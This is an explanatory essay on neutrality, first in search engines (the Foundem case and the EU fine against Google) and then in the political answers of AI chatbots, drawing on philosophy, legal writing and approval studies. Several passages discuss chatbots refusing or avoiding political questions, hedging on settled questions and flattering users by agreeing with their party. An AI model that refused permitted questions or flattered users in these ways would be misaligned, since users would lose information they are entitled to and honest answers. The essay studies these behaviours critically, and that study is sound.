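In *Shaping the web*, first published in 2000, Introna and Nissenbaum (2007) argued that search engines raise political questions as well as technical ones. They found that search engines systematically gave prominence to some kinds of sites and excluded others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. In *Algorithmic neutrality*, Phillips-Brown (2024) attributes this partly to how heavily search engines of the time relied on counting the links to a page, which favoured sites that were already prominent, even when a less popular page would have been more useful. According to Granka (2010), Introna and Nissenbaum doubted that the market would fix this, because they didn't expect enough choice and competition in search.

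The best-known complaint came from Adam and Shivaun Raff, who started a British price-comparison site called Foundem in 2005. On June 26, 2006, Google changed its algorithm and Foundem fell from the top three results to positions in the 70s. Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it near the top. In December 2009, Adam Raff wrote in the New York Times that Foundem had in effect been "disappeared" from the internet. He called for "search neutrality", under which a search engine's only editorial policy would be to make its results "comprehensive, impartial and based solely on relevance".

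Balkinization (2009), a legal blog, predicted that Google would attribute Foundem's obscurity to entirely neutral ranking practices. Outsiders couldn't check that explanation because Google's algorithm was a trade secret.

Regulators in the United States and Europe came to different conclusions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closed its investigation of search bias in January 2013, finding that the changes Google's competitors complained about could plausibly have benefited users. The European Commission considered a settlement with clearer labels and a few links to rivals, but in June 2017 it fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. The Commission's *Antitrust* (2017) announced that Google had 90 days to stop or pay up to 5 per cent of its parent company's average daily turnover.

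Google appealed twice and lost both times. The lower court rejected a finding of harm to competition in general search as unproven, but kept the whole fine. The EU's highest court dismissed the final appeal on September 10, 2024, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024).

### Eight things neutrality could mean

The law professor James Grimmelmann had argued in *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) that search neutrality is not a clear idea, though the later European judgment against Google might suggest that it is. He found eight meanings of the phrase in its supporters' writings and concluded that none of them would lead to sensible regulation. The table is based on the summary in *No Search Neutrality, Please*, a post by the technology writer Kevin Kelly on The Technium.

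| Meaning | What it would require | Why Grimmelmann rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Equality | Don't differentiate among websites | People use search engines because they differentiate |
| Objectivity | Return only the correct results | Users have different goals, so there is rarely one correct result |
| Bias | Don't distort the information landscape | The web is already commercial and full of spam, and a search engine that added no values of its own would reproduce that |
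| Traffic | Don't cut off sites that depend on visitors | No site has a right to keep its old ranking |
| Relevance | Satisfy users as much as possible | Search companies already compete to do this, and regulators can't easily measure it |
| Self-interest | Don't favour the company's own business | Abuse is a real danger, but ordinary rules on disclosure can deal with it |
| Transparency | Publish the algorithm | Spammers would exploit it and competitors would copy it |
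| Manipulation | Rank by general rules, without adjusting individual sites | Engineers couldn't quickly stop sites that exploit loopholes |

Foundem's supporters often pointed out that Yahoo had ranked it highly. Grimmelmann replies, in a passage Goldman quotes in *Grimmelmann on “Search Neutrality”*, that the mistake may have been Yahoo's. He says a legal duty to be relevant would be like "telling a boxer to punch harder". Cutts, who worked for Google, particularly liked that line, as he wrote in *An interesting essay on search neutrality*.

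Keeping engineers ignorant of which sites a change will help or hurt is a poor way to make a search engine neutral, because they sometimes need that knowledge to act against dishonest sites. *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (2012), a post by Grimmelmann on The Laboratorium, gives the example of DecorMyEyes, a dishonest glasses merchant that deliberately enraged customers because their scathing reviews drew attention that raised its ranking. Google changed its algorithm to target sites like this one, which its engineers could not have done without knowing whom the change would hurt.

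His objection to the "bias" meaning also poses a problem for people who want developers to release language models without tuning them. A search engine that adds nothing of its own passes on whatever is on the web, including spam, and an untuned model learns largely from the same web.

A reader commenting on Cutts's post pointed out that Grimmelmann, by defining eight principles separately, made each one easier to rebut, while the complaint that mattered most was about Google favouring its own services. The Raffs conceded that many searches have no right answer, but maintained that a company genuinely looking for the most relevant results could not also discriminate arbitrarily. This demands less than objectivity, because it concerns how a company arrives at a ranking and doesn't require anyone to know the correct one. Grimmelmann's case is also weakest on self-interest, where he thinks only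 that other laws already cover the complaint, not that it is confused.

### Conduit, editor or advisor

Grimmelmann (2014), in *Speech Engines*, attributes much of the disagreement to two rival pictures of what a search engine is.

If a search engine is a conduit, like a telephone network, its purpose is to connect websites with their audiences. The law can then require it to treat websites fairly, but it isn't to blame for what they contain. If it is an editor, like a newspaper, its rankings are opinions, and the government can't rearrange them any more than it can rewrite a front page, though the search engine can be liable for what it chooses to publish.

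Google has described its search engine's output as subjective or objective, depending on which suited it. In 2006, when a children's website sued over its ranking, Google's lawyer called the company's evaluation of sites "entirely subjective". In 2012, Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, objected that Google's automatic suggestions linked her name with prostitution. Google replied that the suggestions resulted from "several objective factors", including the popularity of search terms. Google's critics were also inconsistent, because they wanted it to show the web as it is except when the results were bad.

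Lower US courts have often accepted the view that a search engine is like an editor. *Search Engines, Social Media, and the Editorial Analogy* (Whitney, 2018) describes a case in which New York democracy activists alleged that the Chinese search engine Baidu had removed their sites from its American results at the Chinese government's request. The court dismissed their lawsuit on the ground that Baidu's choices were protected speech. In another case, Google removed 231 websites belonging to clients of a company that helps sites rank higher. The court held that free speech protected the decision whether it was "fair or unfair, or motivated by profit or altruism".

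Whitney thinks these courts relied too much on comparing search engines to newspapers, which also organize information. A grocery store conveys information too, by putting certain brands at eye level, but hardly anyone would call its layout an editorial. US law schools choose which employers to invite to recruitment fairs, yet the government may require them to admit the military. If a search engine is more like a recruitment fair than a newspaper, a rule requiring it to include rivals might be constitutional. These examples show that the newspaper analogy doesn't settle whether such a rule is constitutional, but they leave open which analogy is right.

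Grimmelmann proposes a third view, in which a search engine is an advisor that helps users reach their own goals. Conduit theorists focus on the websites' speech and editor theorists on the search engine's, and both treat users as an audience. Grimmelmann's column *What to Do About Google?*, in *Communications of the ACM*, compares a search engine to a hotel concierge. Food critics may consider Le Snoot the best restaurant in town, but a guest who wants a grilled cheese sandwich is better off at Dave's Diner. A law that put Le Snoot back at the top of the list would make this guest's search harder.

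A hotel guest can rightly object if a chef bribed the concierge to recommend the chef's restaurant. The law should therefore protect users' access to search engines and require search engines to be loyal to users. Nobody can prove that tomato.org is the correct first result for "tomato". But if Google's own data show that most people who search for "tomato" would rather see tomato.org, Google deceives them by putting tomato.com first, because it presents the list as the best it can do while knowing that it could do better.

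This distinction is useful because it replaces an unanswerable question about the right ranking with a question about what the company believed when it chose one. Grimmelmann thinks it also explains the FTC's decision, which depended on Google's aim of satisfying its users. The lawsuit over the 231 websites shows how much this approach differs from treating a search engine as an editor. The plaintiff also complained that Google had falsely claimed not to censor its results. This made no difference to the court, although a dishonest advisor would make exactly that kind of false claim.

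The advisor theory has two limitations. First, proving disloyalty requires internal records that most users will never see, and a company that sincerely overrates its own products has not deceived anyone. Second, loyalty means giving users what they want. That standard is sensible for recommending restaurants, but less so for factual claims, because people sometimes want to read things that are false.

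### Neutral relative to an aim

Milo Phillips-Brown, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, gives the most exact definition of neutrality in this debate, on which a system is neutral relative to an aim only if no value external to that aim affects its results. If the law tells an agency to distribute vaccines to save the most lives, and the agency withholds them from provinces that voted for the opposition, the agency isn't neutral, because a political value has influenced a practice whose aim is to save lives. The value-free ideal for science is a special case in which the aim is truth and the external values are non-epistemic.

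Search engines usually aim for relevance. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told Congress in 2018 that giving users the most relevant information was the company's "true north". A search engine with that aim is neutral only if relevance alone affects its rankings.

Neutrality in this sense isn't always good. In December 2016, the top Google result for a search asking whether the Holocaust happened was a page from the neo-Nazi site Stormfront giving supposed reasons why it didn't. A denial is relevant to that question, so the page may well have belonged near the top for a search engine that ranked only by relevance. Google soon demoted it. The demotion departed from neutrality if relevance was still Google's only aim, because truth is a different value, but not if Google was aiming at both. Phillips-Brown also points out that a company's stated aim may differ from its real one. A search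 engine secretly built to help a political party could be neutral relative to that purpose, so calling a system neutral means little without specifying the aim.

Phillips-Brown then argues that even a search engine that honestly aims at relevance can't be neutral:

1. Relevance has several dimensions, such as how closely a page is about the topic, how popular its subject is and how much information it contains.
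2. Some pages are more relevant than others on one dimension and less relevant on another.
3. To rank such pages, somebody has to decide how much each dimension counts.
4. The aim of relevance doesn't determine those weights.
5. Therefore some other value has to help determine the ranking.

Suppose someone searches for "hurricane". Page A explains in detail how hurricanes form and gives the history of an obscure storm. Page B covers the science briefly and is mostly about Hurricane Katrina, which far more people discuss. On a scale from 0 to 1, Page A scores 0.9 for aboutness and 0.2 for popularity, and Page B scores 0.4 and 0.8. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives a total for each page.

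| Weight on aboutness | Weight on popularity | Page one | Page two | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | Page one |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Page two |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.68 | Page two |

Page one ranks first whenever aboutness has a weight above roughly 0.55. The pages and the search are the same in every row.

Even equal weights are not neutral, because their effect depends on how someone has divided up the dimensions. If an engineer used two measures of popularity, links and visits, and one measure of another quality, equal weights would make popularity count for two-thirds of the total.

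One objection is that the searcher's purpose determines the weights. When a priest asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "that's where the money is". The priest wanted to know why Sutton stole at all, but another robber might want to know why he chose banks. If both typed the same question into a search engine, they would find different pages relevant.

Phillips-Brown accepts that purposes matter and that some of them may settle the weights completely. But a child who is just curious about hurricanes has no particular aspect in mind, so her purpose doesn't determine whether the science or Katrina should come first. This reply is convincing, but it limits the conclusion, because a search engine might be neutral when someone wants a particular dentist's phone number and fail to be neutral only when people are exploring a subject. Those are also the searches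 in which ranking most affects what people learn.

A company could instead test both rankings on users and keep the one that more of them prefer. That is sensible, but it relies on another value judgment, that search should serve the majority, and people with unusual interests will get worse results.

Choosing the weights at random doesn't make a search engine neutral either. If two Democrats and four Republicans are running for president and a newspaper can interview only one of them, it can't be neutral both between candidates and between parties. If it draws one of the six names from a hat, a Republican is twice as likely to get the interview as a Democrat. If it tosses a coin to pick the party and then draws a name from that party, each Democrat has a one-in-four chance and each Republican has a one-in-eight chance.

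The most debatable claim in the argument is that the weights have no correct values. Some philosophers believe there is always a fact about which of two things is better overall, and Phillips-Brown assumes otherwise without arguing for it at length. But even if correct weights existed, no engineer knows what they are, so a company would still have to choose weights on other grounds.

### What regulators can still punish

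Phillips-Brown argues that accusing Google of bias can make sense even if some external value influences every search engine, because such a value can either complement relevance or override it. It complements relevance when it helps to choose among weights that relevance leaves open, as in the hurricane example. It overrides relevance when it causes a less relevant page to rank above a more relevant one. Companies can avoid overriding relevance, but some external value has to complement it, so in that case people can only complain about which value a company used.

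Suppose the search company owns a third page about hurricanes, which scores 0.3 for aboutness and 0.1 for popularity. The other two pages score higher on both measures, so no choice of weights could put the company's page first. If it appears at the top anyway, its position is due to something other than relevance.

Real cases are rarely this simple, because people also dispute the scores. The European case relied on evidence that was easier to obtain. In 13 countries, Google placed its own shopping results at or near the top, in boxes with pictures. Competitors' results appeared as plain blue links, and Google's algorithms could demote them in a way that didn't apply to its own service. So the Commission could compare how Google treated two similar services without working out the ideal list of results for a shopper.

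The Court of Justice of the European Union was careful not to turn this into a general duty of neutrality. It said that a dominant company doesn't always break the law by favouring its own products, and that its decision depended on the market and Google's conduct. Grimmelmann had warned that self-serving changes often help users too. For example, a map beside a list of restaurants promotes Google Maps but also saves people a click. He also defended Google's penalties for price-comparison sites, because hundreds of them offered almost nothing that the others didn't.

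Despite his scepticism, he accepted that antitrust law and rules against hidden advertising should apply to search companies, and cited a report that Baidu had demoted sites that refused to buy advertisements. After the FTC had rejected a neutrality principle, Crane also looked for a narrower rule in *After Search Neutrality*, and proposed distinguishing between promotion and demotion. The European judgment supports this general approach, because regulators didn't need a complete definition of neutrality to prove a particular kind of favouritism. However, Foundem waited 18 years after its fall in the rankings for the final ruling.

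### One answer instead of a list

Phillips-Brown notes that his argument also applies to AI systems that answer a question directly. A chatbot asked about hurricanes could explain how they form, discuss global warming or describe what happened to New Orleans, and an instruction to be relevant doesn't determine how much space each should get.

But the choice has a larger effect when the system gives a single answer. In the example above, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 put page two in second place, where the searcher can still see it. A chatbot that makes the same choice but has room for only one of the two pages leaves out the material about Katrina. Many chatbots link to their sources, and users can ask follow-up questions, but it is hard for them to ask about material they don't know is missing.

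A chatbot also writes the result itself. When journalists asked about the Stormfront page, Google said that showing a hate site in its results didn't mean the company endorsed the site's views. That is a reasonable defence of a list of links, but it doesn't work for a sentence the company's own system wrote, and courts have held companies responsible for some such sentences. A list can also include both articles that say "terrorists" and articles that say "militants", while a chatbot has to choose its own words.

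Relevance can't be the only aim of a chatbot that makes factual claims. A search engine can list both a claim and its denial and leave the reader to judge, but an answer that asserted both would contradict itself. The chatbot has to assert one or report that the matter is uncertain. Somebody then has to decide how to balance truth, relevance and probably brevity, since an extra qualification may make an answer more accurate but harder to use.

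The conduit fits a chatbot worst of Grimmelmann's three pictures, because a chatbot doesn't just pass on other people's pages. The advisor fits a chatbot better than a search engine, since a user can explain what they want and the chatbot can ask about it. A duty of loyalty would forbid a company to train its chatbot to present recommendations of the company's own products as impartial advice. The company could still make the many choices about emphasis that no rule can settle.

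Loyalty is harder to define when the question is political. Search companies can learn what users want from their clicks, but people may prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, and one that told every user their party was right could be popular without being honest. A regulator also can't rely on ownership, as the Commission did. Google owned one shopping service and not the others, so it was clear which results it had a motive to favour. A chatbot's developer doesn't own the case for a higher minimum wage or the case against it, so anyone who accuses the developer of favouring one has to explain what treating them equally would mean.

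## Definitions of political neutrality for AI systems

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the federal minimum wage should rise to $15 an hour. Its developer could treat supporters and opponents equally by not trying to help either, by using rules for the answer that don't depend on which side is right, or by making sure the answer doesn't persuade more people to join one side than the other. A chatbot can meet one of these definitions of neutrality without meeting the others, so people who all want neutral AI may want incompatible things.

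### Aim, procedure and effect

The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished these ideas in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He was writing about how a state should treat citizens who disagree about what makes a life good, but the distinctions also apply to how a developer treats its users.

- Neutrality of aim: the state doesn't set out to promote one outlook over another.
- Neutrality of procedure: the state can justify its decisions without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to values such as impartiality and consistency.
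- Neutrality of effect: the state's actions don't make people more likely to adopt one outlook than another.

Rawls claimed only neutrality of aim for his theory of justice. Dai and Xiao (2025) report in *Embracing Contradiction* that he thought neutrality of effect was impossible, because schools and similar institutions inevitably influence what people believe. Neutrality of effect would also be undesirable in a chatbot. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that a system that never changed anyone's political opinions would have to hide the facts most likely to change them.

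Neutrality of aim, by contrast, is too easy to satisfy. In *Liberal Neutrality*, Patten imagines legislators who give one church official status because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority, without caring whether its teachings are true. They don't aim to promote the religion, yet most people would call the policy biased. Patten also proposes neutrality of treatment, which compares what the state gives each side. If a council opens a field to any team that signs up, it treats softball and cricket players the same, even if the town has too few cricketers to make up a game.

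The equivalent for a chatbot is even-handedness, which means answering matching requests from opposing political sides with equal willingness, depth and quality. If one user wants a speech for gun control and another wants one against it, anyone can compare the speeches without knowing the developer's motives or how the audience later voted. A plain question such as the one about the minimum wage is harder, because the developer must also decide which views the answer should cover.

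### The argument that neutrality is impossible

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give four theoretical reasons why no AI system can achieve it:

1. Neutrality itself affirms certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
2. The political centre is also a position, so moderate views aren't neutral.
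3. Taking no position favours whichever side is already stronger.
4. Nobody can fully check for neutrality, since effects are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

Political neutrality rests on values that some people reject. Theocrats and Stalinists don't want a neutral state, and Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010) concludes that nobody can justify one to them on neutral grounds. But people can be neutral for partial reasons. In Patten's example, the United States stays out of a quarrel between Denmark and Norway to preserve its friendship with Sweden. Its motive favours Sweden, but it is still neutral between the other two. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Neutrality, Political*, a neutrality principle that rests on equality or autonomy can't require neutrality about all values. A chatbot could therefore still be neutral between Democrats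 and Republicans, provided both accept tolerance. Fisher and colleagues themselves allow that a neutrality of justification may be possible for people who accept such values.

Iwasa supports the premise about the centre with arithmetic. If one citizen wants −4 units of some good and another wants 6, the state can provide 1, which is 5 away from each. If a third citizen wants exactly 1, that choice favours the third, and no number is equally far from all three. Providing 1,000 would make the three distances almost equal in proportion, but it would be far from what any of them wants. This is a good argument against a chatbot that recommends an $11 minimum wage as a compromise, but not against one that sets out the cases for and against $15 without recommending a figure.

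The premise that silence helps the stronger side rules out neutrality of effect but not neutrality of treatment. Iwasa retells a story in which two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The older, stronger child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that a father who stays out is neutral but unfair to the weaker child. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every question about a referendum treats both campaigns the same, but may leave the richer one with its advantage. The premise isn't always true either, because a model that had learned mostly from the stronger side's writing could help the weaker side by staying silent.

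Nobody can certify that an AI system is perfectly neutral, because neutrality is hard to check, but that doesn't show perfect neutrality is impossible. No number of tosses proves that a coin is exactly fair, but a few hundred will expose a badly loaded one. Researchers can likewise test an AI system for bias by swapping the party names in a request and comparing the replies, or by running experiments on how its answers affect opinion. Fisher and colleagues also give technical reasons for pessimism, but only about perfect neutrality. Training data and human raters bring in bias, and a model whose answers vary at random may be neutral on average and still biased in a particular reply.

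Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should approximate neutrality, and they quote Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". According to Iwasa, however, Raz denied that a state could even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good life, partly because every judgment of neutrality needs a baseline and people have no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. For example, when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war, Uruguay traded with neither. Suppose it could have sold a useful commodity that only one of them lacked. Withholding the commodity might seem to hinder that country, but starting to sell it during the war would ordinarily count as taking sides.

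The lack of an agreed baseline is a more serious problem than the four premises, because it also applies to partial neutrality. People can't say which of two chatbots is closer to neutral until they agree on what to measure. Anyone who calls a system neutral can address this by stating the baseline, as a tester does by specifying which requests count as matching.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose approximations of political neutrality that apply to a single answer (output), to one system's behaviour across all its answers (system), or to all the AI systems people use (ecosystem).

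| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users may miss information they need, such as what their rights are |
| Output | Avoidance | It offers related information without answering | Users may be confused, or read an opinion into it anyway |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable views | Answers get long, and somebody has to decide what is reasonable |
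| Output | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the bias | A labelled answer can still sway people |
| System | Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and matching topics alike | It can't tailor answers to a user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's politics | It may entrench what users already believe |
| System | System transparency | The developer publishes the system's biases | The biases remain |
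| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Developers offer systems with different leanings | Users get contradictory answers, and some systems may spread misinformation |

Even a bare fact can suggest a view. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, and a chatbot avoids the question by replying that the current share is 30 per cent, the user may think the chatbot endorses that figure.

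No system can use all eight approximations at once, since a chatbot that mirrors each user's politics can't also give every user the same answer. Dai and Xiao welcome conflicts of this kind, because each measure reflects what some group means by neutrality, and dropping one would exclude that group's view. Keeping every measure is sensible when evaluating a model, but less useful when deciding what the model should say, because the user gets one answer. Reflective neutrality is also unsuitable for factual questions, which have the same answer for every user.

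The choice between approximations of neutrality can itself be political. Fisher and colleagues tested several now-superseded models on questions drawn from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They had decided that these questions deserved a direct answer. GPT-4o gave one 64.6 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 68.8 per cent of the time and avoided the question another 16.7 per cent. Claude's responses are failures only if universal rights aren't up for debate, which most people in a democracy would accept but some governments would not.

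### Neutrality as equal approval

Stray and colleagues start from the purpose of neutrality. Mediators stay neutral so that both parties will keep trusting them, and a neutral chatbot could similarly give opponents a shared source of information. They therefore survey people on each side of an issue about how far they approve of an answer, rather than inspecting the answer for bias.

Under this definition, the developer first discards any answer if another answer would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. Economists call the remaining answers the Pareto frontier. The developer then chooses the answer on the frontier that minimizes |s₁ − s₂|, where s₁ and s₂ are the two sides' average approval scores. The example below applies this to three possible answers, with approval scored from 0 to 1.

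| Answer | Side one | Side two | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | On the frontier, but the gap is large |
| Balanced | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.02 | Chosen |
| Bland | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | Discarded, because both sides prefer the balanced answer |

The bland answer has no gap, so a definition based only on equality would select it. Discarding it avoids the absurdity in Iwasa's example, where a state becomes more neutral by giving everyone something they don't want. The definition also doesn't just maximize total approval. If side one's score for the one-sided answer were 0.95 and side two's were 0.35, that answer would have the highest average, but the definition would still select the balanced one.

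In theory, there is a single best point, where the frontier crosses the line of equal approval. In practice, developers can test only a few answers, and the smallest gap in approval may then be a poor guide. Suppose one answer on the frontier scores 0.60 with side one and 0.58 with side two, while another scores 0.59 and 0.70. Under the definition, the first answer is better because its gap is smaller, although switching to the second would lower side one's approval by only 0.01 and raise side two's by 0.12. Under a rule that maximizes the lower of the two scores, the second answer is better. Stray and colleagues tried both rules on their data and got similar results.

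### What people approved of

To test the definition, Stray and colleagues chose 20 contested American issues, including abortion, deportation and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue they took ten questions from Reddit posts (with one exception, which they wrote themselves), ranging from strongly in favour of a policy to strongly against it. They collected default answers from five models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT 5.4, Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

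The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each stated their position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. For each answer, they rated their agreement with seven statements, such as "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree), which produced 208,152 ratings in total. The approval scores below are averaged over all 20 issues.

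| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues on which it was the most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |

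On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. These scores are average ratings, not the share of people who agreed, so 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" (0.5) than to "agree" (0.75). The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both sides, while those on abortion and healthcare scored lower.

Each side's approval of the balanced answer was about 0.06 lower than its approval of an answer written for that side. Ratings of fairness fell by 2 per cent at most. These small average declines are encouraging for developers who fear that partisans will abandon a balanced chatbot. But approval fell much further on some topics, by 26 per cent among conservatives on abortion and by 14 per cent among liberals on cutting police budgets, because people objected to including the other side at all.

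The default answers, except Grok's, pleased liberals more than conservatives. This difference probably has more to do with what the answers contain than with conservatives liking AI less, since both sides rated GPT's balanced answers almost equally. The lean also varied by issue. Most of the default answers did better with the conservative side on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech. Grok's default answers pleased both sides almost equally on average, but they leaned liberal on abortion and conservative on deportation. Like the bland answer in the example, they were usually off the frontier, because other answers pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. They were on it for only 5 per cent of issues.

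The study is large, but only about 19 people rated each of its 1,600 answers, so it is much better evidence about kinds of answers than about particular ones. GPT 5.4 wrote all the balanced answers, in one short format, and nobody knows whether the other models would do as well. The fairest comparison is between GPT's balanced and default answers, where balance raised conservative approval by 0.08 and lowered liberal approval by 0.03.

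### When the parties disagree about facts

An obvious objection to this definition is that people can approve of false answers. Stray and colleagues deliberately chose questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Their definition is attractive for value questions because no measurement could show that one side is right. But a chatbot also has to answer factual questions on which the parties disagree, and the definition can give bad results for those.

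Courts and recounts found nowhere near enough fraud to have decided the 2020 US presidential election. Suppose an AI system is asked whether fraud decided it, and a plain "no" scores 0.85 with people who accept the result and 0.25 with people who don't, while an answer that gives arguments for both views and leaves the matter open scores 0.50 and 0.55. Both answers are on the frontier, but the evasive one has a far smaller gap, so it is the one that meets the definition. A more tactful "no" might raise the lower score to 0.40, but its gap would still be larger. The same would happen if one side wrongly believed that nuclear power kills more people than coal for the same amount of electricity, and the system were asked whether it does.

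Stray and colleagues reply that most real controversies involve values, including disagreements about which sources to trust. They also argue that people will mark down misleading arguments, so the need to please both sides should push a model towards accuracy. They cite evidence that a similarly partisan process works in crowdsourced fact-checking, but leave the question of whether it works here to future research.

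The second reply is plausible when one side can catch the other exaggerating. It fails when a whole side sincerely believes something false, because those people will penalize the correction rather than the false claim. In the election example, the evasive answer still wins even though its score among people who accept the result drops from 0.85 to 0.50.

Deciding which views to include raises a similar difficulty. Stray and colleagues suggest dividing the public into a chosen number of groups, k, so that any like-minded group with at least 1/k of the population gets a voice. With four groups, a position would qualify if a quarter of the public held it. They say explicitly that this represents people, not ideas. That seems right for a debate about abortion, but if a quarter of the public held a false belief about a vaccine, that belief would qualify too.

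False balance, or both-sidesism, means presenting two claims as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. Fisher and colleagues list it among the drawbacks of reasonable pluralism, and warn that if one side's information is worse, pursuing neutrality may mean including misinformation. Some of Stray's participants also complained about it, including one who wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". This person was wrong to see false balance in an argument over what public money should pay for, but the complaint would have been fair if the answer had invented a dispute over how much vouchers cost.

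A better answer separates the factual parts of a question from the part about values. If a user asks about a carbon tax, the chatbot can state as fact that human activity is warming the planet, give a range of estimates for how much the tax would cut emissions, and set out both sides' views on who should bear the cost. It can also report that many people reject a well-established fact without suggesting that they may be right. Equal approval from both sides is then a reasonable test for the part about values, and the rest can be judged by the evidence.

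This division isn't always clear. Fisher and colleagues drew up a decision tree for choosing between approximations of neutrality, and found that even "Is climate change caused by human activity?" was difficult to classify because people interpret the tree's own questions differently. Somebody has to decide when evidence is strong enough to stop presenting a dispute as open, and evidence alone can't settle that, as the argument from inductive risk showed. A developer who treats disputes as settled too early will also mislead people, and may favour one party without noticing.

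### The rules developers have written

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model to be fair to people across the political spectrum, offer balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. This reticence applies mainly to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it.

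OpenAI's Model Spec, revised several times in 2025, has a similar rule that the model should take an objective point of view by default. It should give views attention in proportion to the evidence for them, and on contested moral questions it should generally present the strongest case for each position. Someone still has to judge the proportions, but the proportional rule is more flexible than a line between clear and unclear evidence, because a minority view among economists can get a sentence instead of equal space or none.

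xAI describes its goal for Grok as seeking the truth as far as possible. That is a good aim for factual questions, and it gives no reason to split the difference with a falsehood. But it says little about how to answer someone who wants to know whether abortion should be legal, since the two sides could agree on every fact and still disagree. It also leaves open whom to believe. In July 2025, xAI's published instructions for Grok told it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, which is a contestable judgment about sources.

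Companies also test their models for political bias, but Stray and colleagues criticize these tests for considering only the American left and right, not asking people on each side what they think of the answers, and never rigorously defining "balance" or "neutral". Companies' written rules also leave neutrality unclear in the hardest cases. Anthropic and OpenAI would both have a model say that the Earth is round and present both sides on the ethics of abortion. Whether a $15 minimum wage would eliminate many jobs falls between these cases, and a model's answer depends on how the company's staff, raters and training data have shaped its interpretation of the evidence.

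## What measurements of political lean show

A company's rules describe how its model should handle politics, but checking whether the model follows them requires looking at its answers. Researchers have five main ways of measuring political lean, a systematic tendency for a model's answers to favour one side. Each method treats some result as showing no lean, and each can miss something.

| Method | What counts as zero | What it can miss |
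|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | The midpoint of the test's scale | How the model answers ordinary questions in its own words |
| Comparison with opinion surveys | Answers equally close to both parties' supporters, or close to the average citizen's | Whether the public is right |
| Ratings by people of both parties | Raters see neither side favoured | Errors and omissions that raters don't notice |
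| Matched prompts | Opposing requests get equally good help | Lean in answers to plain questions, where the user hasn't picked a side |
| Coding of arguments | Answers contain both sides' arguments | Which side the answer prefers |

### Questionnaires and opinion surveys

Researchers first tested chatbots with political quizzes written for people. The most popular is the Political Compass Test, described in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025). It uses responses to 62 statements to place the test-taker on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. In January 2023, researchers in Munich and Hamburg concluded that ChatGPT had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian orientation", according to Brookings' *The politics of AI*.

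Most researchers worded their prompts to make the model choose between options such as "agree" and "strongly disagree", which real users rarely ask a chatbot to do. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models gave substantively different answers when they weren't forced to choose. The answers also changed with the method of forcing a choice, with small changes of wording, and when the models could reply at length. A model's exact position on the compass therefore means little. The direction of the lean has been steadier, since Rozado (2024) found that models leaned the same way on a range of questionnaires. But questionnaires tend to share the fixed-choice format, so their agreement doesn't show that the lean would persist when models answer freely.

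Whoever writes a political quiz chooses its midpoint. Researchers can avoid relying on that choice by comparing a model with real people. In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) compared ChatGPT's values with the average American's and found a "concerning misalignment". Other researchers measure how far a model is from each party's supporters.

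Suppose a survey asks whether the government should spend more, about the same or less on public transport. Among Democrats, 60 per cent answer "more", 30 per cent "the same" and 10 per cent "less". Among Republicans, the figures are 20, 30 and 50 per cent. A model answers "more" every time. A measure called the Wasserstein distance counts how many steps its answers would have to move, on average, to match each group's:

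- Democrats: (0.3 × 1) + (0.1 × 2) = 0.5
- Republicans: (0.3 × 1) + (0.5 × 2) = 1.3

The model is closer to the Democrats, so this question counts towards a left lean. A model that always answered "about the same" would be 0.7 from both parties, so the test would record no lean, even though keeping spending the same is also a policy.

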